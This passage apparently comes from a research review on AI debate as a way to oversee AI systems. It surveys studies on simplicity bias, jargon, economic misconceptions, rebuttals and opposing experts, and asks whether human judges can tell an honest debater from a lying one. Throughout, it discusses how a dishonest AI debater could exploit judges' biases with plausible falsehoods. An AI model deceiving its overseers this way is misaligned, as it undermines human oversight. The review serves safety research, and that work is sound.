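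To test this, they recruited 71 people from a website for paid tasks and asked them about elves and other imaginary creatures whose diseases resembled Treda's. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single disease or the other two. On a scale running five points in each direction, their answers averaged 2.19 points toward the single disease, an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations. The other group judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms. Their answers averaged 1.41 points toward the elf with two diseases, an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Neither group was told how common the diseases were or how often they caused symptoms.

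If a cause always produces its effects, every explanation fits the evidence equally well, and only the prior probability matters. Most psychology experiments that found a strong preference for simplicity, including Lombrozo's, used causes of this type. When Johnson and colleagues made the causes less reliable, the preference of 66 participants for a single disease fell from 3.81 points to between 2.5 and 3.0, which is still strong. The odds did not justify the drop, because the single disease was about as likely to produce both symptoms as the two diseases together.

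The preference for a single cause also depended on the subject. In the last experiment, 390 people judged explanations of physical events, such as odd patterns in ultraviolet waves, and social ones, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team. When the causes were unreliable, they favored a single cause by 2.15 points for physical events and 1.22 for social events. People seem to expect social events to have more causes. Hobbhahn's examples all concern social life, so the liar's advantage is probably smaller in them than Lombrozo's experiments about aliens suggest.

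The preference for simple explanations doesn't disappear, however, which puzzled Johnson and colleagues. In an earlier experiment with 174 people, participants thought two causes fitted social events better than one and saw no difference in prior probability. Together, those judgments should lead people to prefer the complex explanation. One possible reason they didn't is that the last experiment gave exact percentages for how often each cause worked, which may have kept people from using complexity as a guide. Debates about housing or trade seldom include such percentages.

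A debater would look for a fact like the smoke from the engine. An honest debater who only insists that housing is complicated is asking the judge to accept an explanation that sounds less likely from the start. The opponent-heuristic account predicts that it will work better to point out that rents also rose in streets where the tenants own the buildings, which landlords' greed can't explain. Johnson and colleagues didn't test this prediction in an argument between two people.

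### Jargon and the feeling of understanding

Complex true explanations often need technical terms, which affect judges in two ways. The first is through processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Statements tend to seem truer when they are easy to read or when people have seen them before. This should help a familiar slogan and hurt an explanation full of terms like "price elasticity". The effect differs from belief bias because a sentence can be easy to read without matching what the judge already believes.

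The second effect helps the side that uses the terms. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* notes that some earlier researchers found that jargon made explanations seem better, while others found it harmful. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and found that, under some conditions, jargon made explanations more satisfying but harder to understand. They found that this happens because laypeople assume the jargon fills a gap in an otherwise incomplete explanation.

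For example, someone who reads that rents rose "because of inelastic supply" may notice a missing step and assume that the word "inelastic" covers it, as it does for an economist. But a liar can say that a rent cap "corrects the landlord's monopsony premium", and a judge who doesn't know the term may give it the same credit. Lim and Oppenheimer mention similar findings that neuroscience and mathematics can make an explanation seem better without good reason.

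*Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (Horizons, 2025) quotes Lombrozo as saying that "jargon can support illusions of understanding". A related idea in psychology is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. This illusion matters for slogans as well as jargon, because a judge who feels sure that rent control ends shortages may never have asked where the extra homes would come from.

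Cruz and Lombrozo found that trying to explain something themselves made people less generous toward poor explanations that contained jargon, and more accurate about their own ability to explain. In a debate, an opponent of rent control could ask the judge to explain why it works before saying anything about supply and demand. However, a judge who can't explain that probably can't explain why building more homes works either, so the honest debater could lose some support if the other side used the same exercise against the true answer.

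### Corrections from a neutral source

Lombrozo's last experiment, with 48 students, comes closer to rebuttal. In it, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 250 had one of the other diseases and 220 had the other. At these odds, 61% of students in the second experiment had chosen the simple explanation. This time, Lombrozo told some students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including 73 with the two that together explained the symptoms. Only 17% of these students chose the simple explanation. The other students didn't get this information but had to name the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of these, 46% chose the simple one, which was not reliably different from 61%. Telling judges how often two causes occur together may therefore do more than telling them to care about truth.

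In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo ran three studies with 982 people to find the error behind the preference. Their example is a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would make it run slow and a winding malfunction would make it skip. Suppose each fault is present in 80% of such clocks, independently of the others. Then 3.2% of the clocks (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) have only misplaced plugs and 12.8% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) have only the other two faults, so the two-fault explanation is four times as likely. But someone who forgets that each explanation also requires the other faults to be absent will compare 80% with 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and choose the plugs.

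Participants tended to make this mistake even when the explanations stated which causes were absent. They made it less often when the absence of a cause was necessary for the effects to occur, or when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo described the absence as a cause with its own effects. The opponent in the rent-control debate similarly drew attention to an absence by pointing out that the city's register listed too few empty apartments.

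The corrections in these studies came from the experimenters, whom participants had no reason to distrust. A debater's correction comes from someone trying to win, and the other debater will contradict it. In a debate over the alien problem, the liar could say that doctors had tested only the sickest aliens, so the count of 73 was too high. The students would then have to decide whom to believe about the count, which is a different task from choosing between one disease and two.

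Lombrozo's students also had no opinion about Tritchet's syndrome before they arrived. A debate judge who has complained about landlords for years may resist numbers about them, whereas the students immediately accepted the numbers they were given.

Lim and Oppenheimer also summarize O'Keefe's meta-analyses, which pool the results of many persuasion studies. People preferred arguments that mentioned the opposing view and refuted it over arguments that only acknowledged it. One speaker wrote both sides of each argument, so no opponent could reply. In a debate, either side can refute a weak version of the other's case, but an honest debater can object that this is not the case they made.

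The 17% who kept the simple explanation of Treda's symptoms had also heard only the correction. A liar's plausible answer to it might raise that share back toward 61%, and an honest debater's next reply might lower it again.

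## Economic beliefs with a short intuition and a long explanation

Most people already have opinions about rents, wages and foreign goods before an experiment begins, whereas they had none about the alien diseases. Economists have long complained that these opinions are easier to state than to correct. In *Economic Sophisms* (1845), Bastiat made this complaint about supporters of French tariffs. He wrote that they "need only a few words to set forth a half-truth", while free traders had to resort to "long and arid dissertations" to show that it was only half true.

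Bastiat's explanation was that a tariff does good in one place and harm in many. A tariff on foreign cloth keeps a local mill open, and everyone can see the mill. The cost is spread thinly across everyone who buys cloth, and finding it requires tracing the tariff's effects from one market to the next. He also pointed out that the facts in these half-truths are often correct. A new machine may really put 30 people out of work. A judge who checks each fact will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in what the argument leaves out.

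But his own refutations are often short. One popular argument of his day was that scarcity makes people rich, because producers charge more when goods are scarce. He answered, in about as many words, that everyone is also a buyer, and buyers are better off when goods are plentiful. He then asked readers to imagine counting all the wheat, cloth and iron in France, removing the barriers to imports, and counting again three months later. In his best-known essay, candlemakers petition the government to make people cover their windows because the sun is competing with them unfairly, and readers can see what is wrong with this without a theory of trade.

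Bastiat imagined readers objecting that tearing down an error isn't enough without offering something constructive. He replied that tearing down an error builds up the opposite truth. His complaint is an early version of Tyre's argument, but his method is much closer to what Shah recommends to an honest debater.

### Four claims and the textbook answers

Hobbhahn and Tyre use four economic examples between them.

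| Claim | Intuition | Textbook answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control gives more people access to housing | More people can pay a low rent than a high one | Owners sell or convert their apartments and builders build fewer, so there are fewer to rent |
| Tariffs make a country richer | Buying at home keeps money and jobs at home | Buyers pay more, and industries that use imports or sell abroad lose business |
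| Immigrants take jobs | Each newcomer fills a job that someone else could have had | Newcomers also spend money, which creates jobs, and they often do different work |
| A minimum wage helps the low-paid | Employers have to pay them more | Employers hire fewer people when labor costs more |

The textbook answers also fit in a sentence. Persuading someone that they are correct takes longer, and economists do not fully agree on some of these claims.

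Economists come closest to agreement on rent control. When the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether rent limits had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, about 95% of the answers, weighted by the economists' confidence, were negative. Polls in several countries have found that more than 60% of the public supports rent control.

Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) measured the effects of rent control by comparing small apartment buildings in San Francisco built before and after 1980. In 1994, voters extended rent control to the older buildings but left the newer ones exempt. Landlords of the newly covered buildings cut the number of homes they rented out by 15%, mostly by selling to people who would live there or by redeveloping. Diamond and colleagues estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5%. But existing tenants in those buildings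 were considerably more likely to stay in their homes. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, reviewed 196 studies for a British free-market think tank and also warned of less housing, less mobility among workers, and higher rents in uncontrolled homes.

Some writers think economists dismiss rent control too quickly. Current Affairs' *Rent Control Is Fine, Actually* argues that its effects are complex and that calling it "bad economics" is a mistake. *Evil rent control revisited*, a blog post about Berlin, accuses economists of describing good results as bad ones because rent control is taboo among them. Neither piece refutes the San Francisco estimates, which include benefits for sitting tenants as well as harms to people looking for an apartment. A debater defending rent control can cite those estimates accurately if the question is whether it "works". The claim in the table is easier to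 refute because it is about how many people have access to housing.

Economists also largely agree about tariffs. In 2018, not one member of the Chicago panel agreed that new American tariffs on steel and aluminum would improve Americans' welfare. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019) found that American buyers paid almost the full cost of that year's tariffs through higher prices. In theory, though, a large country can gain from a small tariff if nobody retaliates, because buying less of a product can force foreign sellers to lower their prices. The short claim that free trade is good for everyone is also false, because trade can do lasting damage in particular places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from Chinese imports.

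Much of the argument about immigration concerns Miami, where a sudden arrival of Cubans in 1980 increased the labor force by about 7%. Card (1990) found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. Borjas (2017) looked only at men who hadn't finished high school and found that their wages fell by 10% to 30%. Clemens and Hunt (2019) replied that the survey behind these figures had begun to include more low-earning Black men at about the same time, which could account for the fall. The general claim that immigrants take jobs has little support, but economists still disagree about whether immigration hurts the workers most similar to the newcomers.

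American polls also show that the short intuition doesn't always win. In a 2020 Pew survey, 77% of adults said that undocumented immigrants mostly fill jobs that citizens don't want, and 64% said the same of legal immigrants. In early 2025, 81% told Gallup that they saw foreign trade mainly as an opportunity for growth. These questions differ from Hobbhahn's slogans, and opinions on both subjects change with the news. Still, most respondents gave answers that don't fit the slogans, without having heard a formal debate. Rent control and tariffs are the two falsehoods about which economists agree most, and only rent control had clear majority support in these polls.

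### The minimum wage

Tyre's main example, the minimum wage, fits his argument least well. He allowed in a footnote that better arguments might exist, and one of them challenges the textbook assumption that an employer can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage.

Suppose a café can hire ten workers at $10 an hour, but must pay everyone $11 to hire an eleventh. The hourly wage bill would go from $100 to $121, so the eleventh worker would add $21. If each worker brings in $15 an hour, the café stops at ten. If the law sets a minimum wage of $11, ten workers cost $110 and eleven still cost $121. The eleventh now adds only $11, so the café hires that person, and the minimum wage has raised both pay and employment. A minimum of $16 would close the café, since no worker brings in that much.

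Economists call an employer in the café's position a monopsonist, and they disagree about how common such employers are. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019) examined 138 increases in American state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. After each increase, they counted how many jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared and how many paying that much or slightly more appeared. The two numbers nearly matched, so the total number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years, but the researchers found some signs of job losses in industries that compete with producers elsewhere. Neumark and Shirley (2022) reviewed three decades of American research and found that about 79% of studies estimated a loss of employment.

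The Chicago panel was also divided in 2013, when 34% of members agreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs and 32% disagreed. *The persistence of economic misconceptions* (2021), a post on an economics blog, treats support for rent control as a plain error but exempts the minimum wage because economists still reasonably debate it.

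In a debate on the minimum wage, either side could have the simple false explanation. To a judge who has taken one economics course, "employers buy less labor when it costs more" is short, familiar and apparently scientific. If the minimum is modest and the local employers resemble the café, the honest debater has to explain the wage bill. If the minimum is very high, the honest debater may be able to use the textbook answer. The judge can't tell which case applies from how long each explanation is or how much it sounds like economics.

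A judge could ask what most experts think. That would have given a good answer on rent control, but it doesn't on the minimum wage. It also wouldn't help with many of the questions people want to use debate for, because the AI systems may know more about them than any human expert.

Experimenters face the same problem, because they need to know the true answer to measure judge accuracy, and "does a minimum wage help the low-paid?" has no agreed answer. They could ask a narrower question, such as whether the number of low-wage jobs in one state fell within five years of a particular increase. That would make the experiment possible but remove much of what makes the original question hard to judge. An experiment limited to questions that economists have settled would also miss the cases in which the textbook is too simple.

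### Why people hold these beliefs

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan used a 1996 survey of 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists. The public was much more worried than the economists about imports, immigration and layoffs. The gap remained after Caplan adjusted for income, education and political views, so he concluded that economists' wealth or conservatism did not fully explain it.

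Caplan's explanation is that mistakes about policy cost the individual voter almost nothing. Suppose a bad law would cost a voter $10,000, and the voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected cost of voting for it is a tenth of a cent. People can therefore keep any belief they find comforting, although they would drop it if they had to bet their savings on it. He calls this rational irrationality. If he is right, a debate judge who earns money for correct verdicts should be much harder to fool than a voter.

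Bennett and Friedman (2008) replied that people can't decide to stay wrong about something unless they already suspect the truth. In their view, voters are mostly unaware of how much they don't know. Paying them to be accurate might change little, because someone who is already sure that rent control makes housing easier to get sees no reason to look further. An opponent who gives them a reason to look further could help more than the payment.

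Caplan's comparison also treats the economists' answers as correct. That is reasonable for tariffs, where the evidence is strong, but economists can be wrong as a group, and their views on the minimum wage have changed since the 1990s.

Boyer and Petersen (2018) attribute these errors to human evolution. They use the term "folk-economic beliefs" for the views of people without training in economics, such as the idea that one country's gain from trade is another's loss. They argue that people evolved ways of thinking suited to small groups, where they needed to notice rival groups and members who took more than they gave. In their account, news about foreign exporters triggers suspicion of a rival group, and news about immigrants triggers suspicion of people who take without contributing. This could explain why the same person may believe both that immigrants take all the jobs and that they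 live on welfare.

In a published reply, Samuel Johnson, who had proposed the opponent heuristics with Valenti and Keil, doubted that rivalry between groups could explain why people see trade as a contest. He suggested that people confuse money with wealth and fail to consider the buyer's point of view. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2022) later asked people about ordinary purchases, with no foreigners involved. Participants often said that the buyer was no better off afterwards, even though the buyer had chosen to buy.

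The two explanations call for different rebuttals. If people overlook the buyer, an honest debater can ask why anyone would buy something worth less to them than the money they pay. If people see foreign countries as enemies, that question may not help, and the debater would have to show that the tariff hurts the judge's own country.

### Voters who overlook what happens next

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, propose that voters generally make the mistake of judging a policy as if other people's behavior would stay the same. A cap on rents, for example, would help every tenant if landlords and builders carried on as before.

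They tested the idea with laboratory games in which participants could vote to change the rules. In a similar game with invented numbers, two players each choose to cooperate or be selfish. Each gets $6 if both cooperate and $3 if both are selfish. If only one is selfish, that player gets $8 and the other gets $1. Each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, so both end up with $3.

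Now suppose the players can vote for a tax of $1 on cooperating and $4 on being selfish. Every outcome pays less than before, so a voter who expects nobody to change their behavior will reject the tax. But the tax makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so both players cooperate and get $5 each, which is $2 more than they got without the tax.

In the experiment, a majority of participants voted against policies of this kind. They also supported policies that raised their direct payoffs but rewarded selfishness, which left everyone worse off. Dal Bó and colleagues showed that participants underestimated how much others would change their behavior and that this error caused some of the bad votes. Because the votes affected real earnings, Caplan's argument that people lose little by being wrong does not easily explain these errors.

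The result supports the worry that judges start out on the wrong side, since participants made the error in a game that has nothing to do with landlords or foreigners. It also suggests that an honest debater in the rent-control case might do better to ask what a landlord would do the day after the cap takes effect than to explain the theory of supply and demand. Nobody argued with the participants in this way, so we don't know how many would have changed their votes.

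Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tried changing the policy instead of the voters. Participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would make them better off. When the reform resembled a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others, 27.5% voted for it. Adding priority incentives, which make a reform attractive even to voters who misjudge how others will react, raised support to 41.7%. A reform based entirely on these incentives won 70% of the vote. Most of the change came from participants with this bias.

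These participants made better decisions, though they may not have understood the game any better. Shah hopes that a debate judge can similarly reach the right verdict without learning the whole explanation. A dishonest debater could use the same technique by looking for a harmful reform whose direct effects are pleasant.

### Correcting beliefs about rent control

The most direct evidence on one of Hobbhahn's examples, rent control, comes from *Dispelling misconceptions about economics* (Brandts, Busom and colleagues, 2022), which compared two texts meant to change people's minds. One, a refutation text, stated the popular belief, said it was wrong, explained the evidence against it, and acknowledged the good intentions that lead people to hold it. The other presented the evidence neutrally, as a textbook would.

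In the laboratory, between 75% and 84% of participants at first believed that rent control would give more families access to housing. After the intervention, 54% to 63% still did. The two texts worked about equally well, but *The persistence of economic misconceptions* notes that an experiment with only 180 participants could have missed a small difference.

BSE's *Dispelling Misconceptions about Rent Control*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that participants had slipped back slightly three weeks later, but that many more of them rejected the belief than at the start. Those who had discussed the text in small teams slipped back less than those who had read it alone.

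The researchers also worked with more than 1,200 first-year economics students in Barcelona, in three yearly cohorts. Students in 2015 had an ordinary lecture and a session of exercises on price controls. According to BSE, 69% of them held the misconception at the start of the semester, and more did by the end. In the 2017 cohort, which discussed the refutation text in class, the share fell. Different students dropped out in different years, so the comparison is less reliable than if students had been randomly assigned what to read. Still, Tyre expected a textbook to correct a false belief, and the 2015 lecture and exercises did not correct this one.

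Shorter texts seem to have done better. In a later online experiment, 1,064 adults in Spain were given a plain text of 392 words, a refutation text of 671 words, or a silent video lasting under three minutes. About 78% held the misconception at the start. Afterwards, about 41% of those given either text held it, compared with 32% of those given the video. The longer texts in the earlier experiment had changed the minds of only about half as many people, but those participants were students and took part under different conditions, so length may not be the reason.

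Two minutes of reading therefore cut the number of believers almost in half, whereas Tyre thought a compelling answer might need a slim textbook. But the texts came from researchers and cited scientific evidence, which gave them an authority that a debater won't have. Participants also gave their final answers within minutes of reading, and they heard no opposing argument. A debater defending rent control could have told them, accurately, that San Francisco's tenants were more likely to keep their homes.

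Hobbhahn's first idea for protecting debate was to choose smart judges. In the online experiment, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were as likely as everyone else to begin with the misconception, but more likely to give it up. Participants took the test after the text or video, which could have influenced their scores, though the average scores were similar in all three groups. If the pattern holds for debate judges, careful thinkers would need an opponent's rebuttal as much as anyone, but would be more likely to change their minds after hearing it.

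### Politics and expert opinion

Brandts, Busom and Lopez-Mayan (2025), in *Do Giving Voice and Social Information Help in Revising a Misconception*, showed all their participants a video about rent control and tested whether social influences affected the result. People's ideology and their tendency to see one person's gain as another's loss were related to whether they began with the misconception, but neither made them less willing to drop it. Information about other viewers' reactions made a difference only when it showed how different groups had reacted. Participants who changed their minds also changed how they intended to vote.

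In a representative survey in Germany for *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, Müller and Gsottbauer (2021) gave some participants estimates of how rent control affects rents and housing supply, and told some about the consensus among economists. This information led people to revise their beliefs and support the policy less. Left-wing participants revised their beliefs the most, which narrowed the political gap.

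Expert opinion alone has sometimes had much less effect. Sapienza and Zingales (2013) compared the Chicago panel's answers on a range of policies with those of ordinary Americans and found an average gap of 35 percentage points. The gap was largest where the economists agreed most. Telling people what the economists thought hardly changed their answers, apparently because they doubted the economists' assumptions. A panelist may answer a question about tariffs assuming that other policies stay the same, while a member of the public wonders whether the government would compensate people who lose their jobs. In a debate, a debater could state that assumption and defend it to the judge.

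Giving people correct numbers can also fail to change their views. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) surveyed people in six countries about immigration. Americans guessed on average that legal immigrants made up about 36% of the population; the true figure was about 10%. Giving people the correct figures didn't increase their support for redistribution. It mostly made them think about immigrants, and people thinking about immigrants wanted less redistribution. An honest debater who corrects a judge's estimate of immigration could win the point about the number and still leave the judge more inclined to vote for the other side.

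## Rebuttal in science disputes, courtrooms and online arguments

The researchers who corrected beliefs about rent control and immigration had no opponent to contradict them. Speakers on the radio, in court and on internet forums often face one, and researchers have studied what their audiences believe afterwards. None of these settings follows all the rules of AI debate, and some of the differences favor the truth.

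### Answering a vaccine denier

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five were about a vaccine against dysomeria, an invented disease, and one was about climate change. In the vaccine experiments, participants heard or read a radio discussion with a man who opposed the vaccine. He argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100% safe, and that the health authorities couldn't be trusted. Before and after the discussion, participants rated how likely they were to get vaccinated, on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100.

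Some participants heard only the denier. Others also heard an advocate for the vaccine, who replied with a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal or both. The topic rebuttal gave facts, for example that independent laboratories screen every batch. The technique rebuttal exposed the denier's trick of demanding the impossible, since no medical product, not even aspirin, can be 100% safe. The technique rebuttal is close to what Shah recommends, because it attacks the denier's argument without teaching anyone how vaccines work.

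The table shows the average change in people's intention to get vaccinated.

| Vaccine experiment | No reply | Facts | Technique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (112 German students) | −19.9 | −9.0 | −7.6 | −5.6 |
| 2 (164 Germans) | −17.0 | −11.8 | −7.0 | −0.7 |
| 3 (201 Germans) | −15.5 | −2.8 | −10.6 | −4.2 |
| 4 (227 Americans) | −12.1 | −4.4 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| 6 (921 Americans) | −13.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

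In Experiment 6, which had more participants than the other five combined, replying with the facts removed 82% of the damage and exposing the denier's technique removed 80%. In the smaller experiments, a single type of reply removed between 30% and 82%. Combining the two appeared to work better in some results, but across all the experiments Schmid and Betsch found no reliable advantage over using one. In the climate experiment, the denier made people's attitudes slightly less favorable but didn't reduce their intention to act, so there was no loss of intention for a reply to reverse.

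The wording of a rebuttal may also matter. In Experiment 3, the advocate ended the technique rebuttal by calling the denier's claims untenable, and it removed only about a third of the damage. Participants who heard it thought less of the advocate's character than those who heard the other replies. In later experiments, the advocate ended by recommending the vaccine.

In all five vaccine experiments, the audience ended up less willing to get vaccinated than before the discussion, whichever reply it heard. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise advocates not to take part if their refusal would cancel the event. But these audiences were mostly willing to vaccinate at the start, with average intentions between 69 and 82 out of 100, whereas someone judging a debate about rent control may already believe the false explanation. The participants most like that judge were those with little confidence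 in vaccines. The denier influenced them more, but a reply also raised their final intention more, by 14 or 15 points compared with about 7 for more confident participants. Schmid and Betsch treat this difference as only suggestive, because they hadn't designed the experiments to detect it.

It isn't clear why the replies worked. Schmid and Betsch checked whether exposing the technique made the denier seem less convincing or made people more aware that he was trying to influence them, and found no support for either explanation. Some participants may have moved toward the advocate because he spoke last.

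The advocate always had the last word, but a debater might not. In an AI debate, the denier could reply that the laboratories screening the vaccine depend on the government for money. He could also use technique rebuttal himself, by accusing the advocate of relying on fake experts. A liar can make that accusation as easily as an honest debater, so the judge has to work out whether it is fair. The advocates in all six experiments were right, so we can't tell from the results whether audiences would reject a false rebuttal of a true claim.

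### Later experiments and a disputed average

In Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 887 people watched a staged television discussion about the same invented disease. In the first of three experiments, with 101 psychology students, a rebuttal again protected attitudes, though its effect on intentions was less certain. Inviting five advocates and one denier worked no better than inviting three of each. Warning viewers beforehand that such programs can make two positions look equally well supported did help, with or without a rebuttal. This warning probably works because viewers can guess which side has the weaker evidence, but the people running an AI debate may not know which side that is.

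*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans, using social media arguments about vaccines and genetically modified food. Rebuttals helped even when the advocate was rude, and leaving the denier unanswered did harm. Readers thought rude speakers were less competent, but in most comparisons rudeness changed their persuasiveness by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

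These results seem to conflict with a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín (2023), who pooled 205 results from 74 reports on corrections of science misinformation. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so they concluded that corrections had not succeeded on average. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the analysis and reproduced its main results.

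Much of the conflict comes from experiments using different comparisons. In Experiment 6 of Schmid and Betsch, people's intention to get vaccinated fell by 2.4 points when an advocate gave the facts and by 13.4 when the advocate was silent. The advocate who gave the facts did well compared with silence, but failed compared with having no discussion at all, because intention still fell. Chan and Albarracín averaged results of both kinds. They defend this in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), reporting that only 28% of the experiments allowed both comparisons. Another 45% measured only how much the correction helped, and 27% only how much of the falsehood's influence remained.

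Debate needs to do well on both comparisons, because an opponent could undo most of the damage a liar does and still leave the judge less accurate than before the debate.

Chan and Albarracín also found that corrections worked better when they were detailed and when people probably already knew both sides of the issue. The critics of debate would expect detail to be a handicap. But these comparisons were between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

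### The fear of too many arguments

For years, people who correct misinformation for a living heard that they should limit detail. In the *Debunking Handbook* (2011), Cook and Lewandowsky warned of an "overkill backfire effect", in which too many arguments against a myth strengthen people's belief in it. They wrote that three arguments might work better than twelve, because "a simple myth is more cognitively attractive than an over-complicated correction". If this were true, an honest debater with a complex explanation would lose support by giving more of it.

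Much of the evidence for the warning came from experiments in which people had to think of the arguments themselves. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways in which a historical event could have ended differently. Listing ten was hard, and those who tried became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. A debate judge doesn't have this difficulty, because the debater supplies the arguments.

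Lewandowsky later helped test the warning in three experiments with Ecker and others, published in 2019, on claims that were neither clearly true nor clearly false. Participants read two counterarguments or four to six. The larger sets reduced belief at least as much as the smaller ones. Irrelevant counterarguments didn't reduce belief, even though participants found them moderately persuasive, so people weren't just counting arguments. Flynn and Li, in *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*, conclude that more evidence helps if it is relevant, but warn that it may not help against a belief that is part of someone's identity.

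These experiments tested up to six arguments, not twelve, and used ambiguous claims that people may hold less firmly than a popular falsehood. The results make it unlikely that a few extra arguments would hurt an honest debater, but they don't cover an explanation as long as Tyre's slim textbook.

Cook and Lewandowsky had also warned that repeating a myth to refute it could make people remember the myth and forget the refutation. PLOS's *Debunking advice debunked* (2017) questions how far to rely on such advice, since the studies tended to be short and artificial. In 2017, Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky found that retractions worked better when they repeated the false information. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson could not reproduce a backfire that other researchers had reported with vaccine myths. Sippitt (2019) reviewed seven major experiments for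 fact-checkers in *The Backfire Effect* and concluded that backfire may sometimes occur but is rare. A debater can therefore probably repeat a false slogan before refuting it without doing harm.

Replying to one slogan with another may not be the best choice, though. In *How do you argue with a science denial meme*, Little and Sulik (2025) studied replies to a popular objection to evolution, which asks why there are still monkeys if people evolved from them. Some replies explained literally what is wrong with the reasoning, while others used an analogy, much like asking why there are still Europeans if many Americans descend from them. Overall, the American participants, who included both people who accepted evolution and people who denied it, rated the literal explanations easier to understand and more persuasive. These ratings may not reflect which replies would change people's minds.

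Cook later studied Skeptical Science, his website of 250 rebuttals to climate myths. In *Quantifying the Impact of Skeptical Science Rebuttals in Reducing Climate Misperceptions*, Cook and colleagues (2025) asked visitors how far they agreed with a climate fact or a myth before and after reading a rebuttal. Belief in the myths fell, and visitors who started with the least accurate beliefs improved most. A rebuttal's readability was not significantly related to how much it helped. The three most successful rebuttals clearly stated a fact to replace the myth, but the three least successful did not. This is some evidence against relying only on refutation, as Shah's honest debater may do. However, six rebuttals are a small sample, most visitors already accepted climate science, and many spent only about a minute on the site.

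Some of the rebuttals also lowered belief in true statements about the climate. A reader who learns that a claim is misleading may become more suspicious of everything on the subject. Jury researchers had already found a similar problem.

### Opposing experts in court

American courts use something like debate to guard against bad science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable expert testimony. The Court relied on cross-examination, opposing evidence and jury instructions to counter weak testimony that is still admitted.

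In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors distinguish flawed research from sound research. Participants read the transcript of an invented trial in which the quality of the defense expert's research varied. The transcript included either no prosecution expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who specifically criticized the defense expert's methods. An opposing expert made participants skeptical of all the expert testimony rather than of the flawed research in particular. They were more likely to convict when a prosecution expert testified, regardless of whether the defense expert's research was sound or whether the prosecution expert discussed its methods.

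Suppose jurors would normally rate a study's reliability at 70 out of 100, whether or not the study is sound. If an opponent teaches them to recognize flaws, they might still give a sound study 70 but a flawed one only 30. Psychologists call this sensitivity. If the opponent merely makes them skeptical, they might give both studies 50. The flawed study's score falls in either case, so researchers who tested only a flawed study could mistake skepticism for sensitivity.

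In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, a forensic expert drew invalid conclusions from a comparison of hairs. When a defense expert explained the limits of this evidence, more jurors voted not guilty. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts. The jurors may have understood what was wrong with the hair comparison, but jurors who distrusted all experts would also have been more likely to vote not guilty.

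Skepticism especially hurts an honest debater who is arguing against a popular belief. A judge who trusts neither debater will probably fall back on what they believed before the debate. If the judge already thought that rent control ends housing shortages, a liar defending that claim only has to make the debate look like a quarrel between experts to win.

In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett ran three more studies to find out why opposing experts had failed to help jurors. She notes that training can teach people to judge the quality of research, which gives some support to the 2018 proposal to train debate judges. Experience in court may not be enough to teach this skill. In an earlier study, which Kovera describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making science clear in court*, she and Bradley McAuliff asked real judges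 whether they would admit an expert's testimony. Serious flaws in the expert's research made no clear difference to the judges' decisions.

AI debate has some protections that a trial lacks. Debaters are supposed to narrow the argument until the judge can check what remains, but jurors in these studies could not ask for a simpler version of the dispute or test a disputed step. Jurors also vote on the defendant's guilt, so doubting the defense expert directly helps the prosecution, while a debate judge votes on which debater argued better. The judge can also be told to ignore prior beliefs, though that instruction may work no better than the one in the hair-comparison trial.

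### Length and success in real arguments

People on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, argue without the scripts used in experiments. Someone posts an opinion, invites others to challenge it, and awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared replies that earned a delta with similar replies to the same post that didn't. The successful replies tended to be longer. They also tended to use different words from the original post, perhaps because they raised new considerations.

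Length may not be why the longer replies succeeded more often. People who know a subject well probably write more about it, and a longer reply has more chances to include the one point that matters to the reader. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers generally prefer the shorter argument. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for their views to be challenged, so they may be more patient than most readers.

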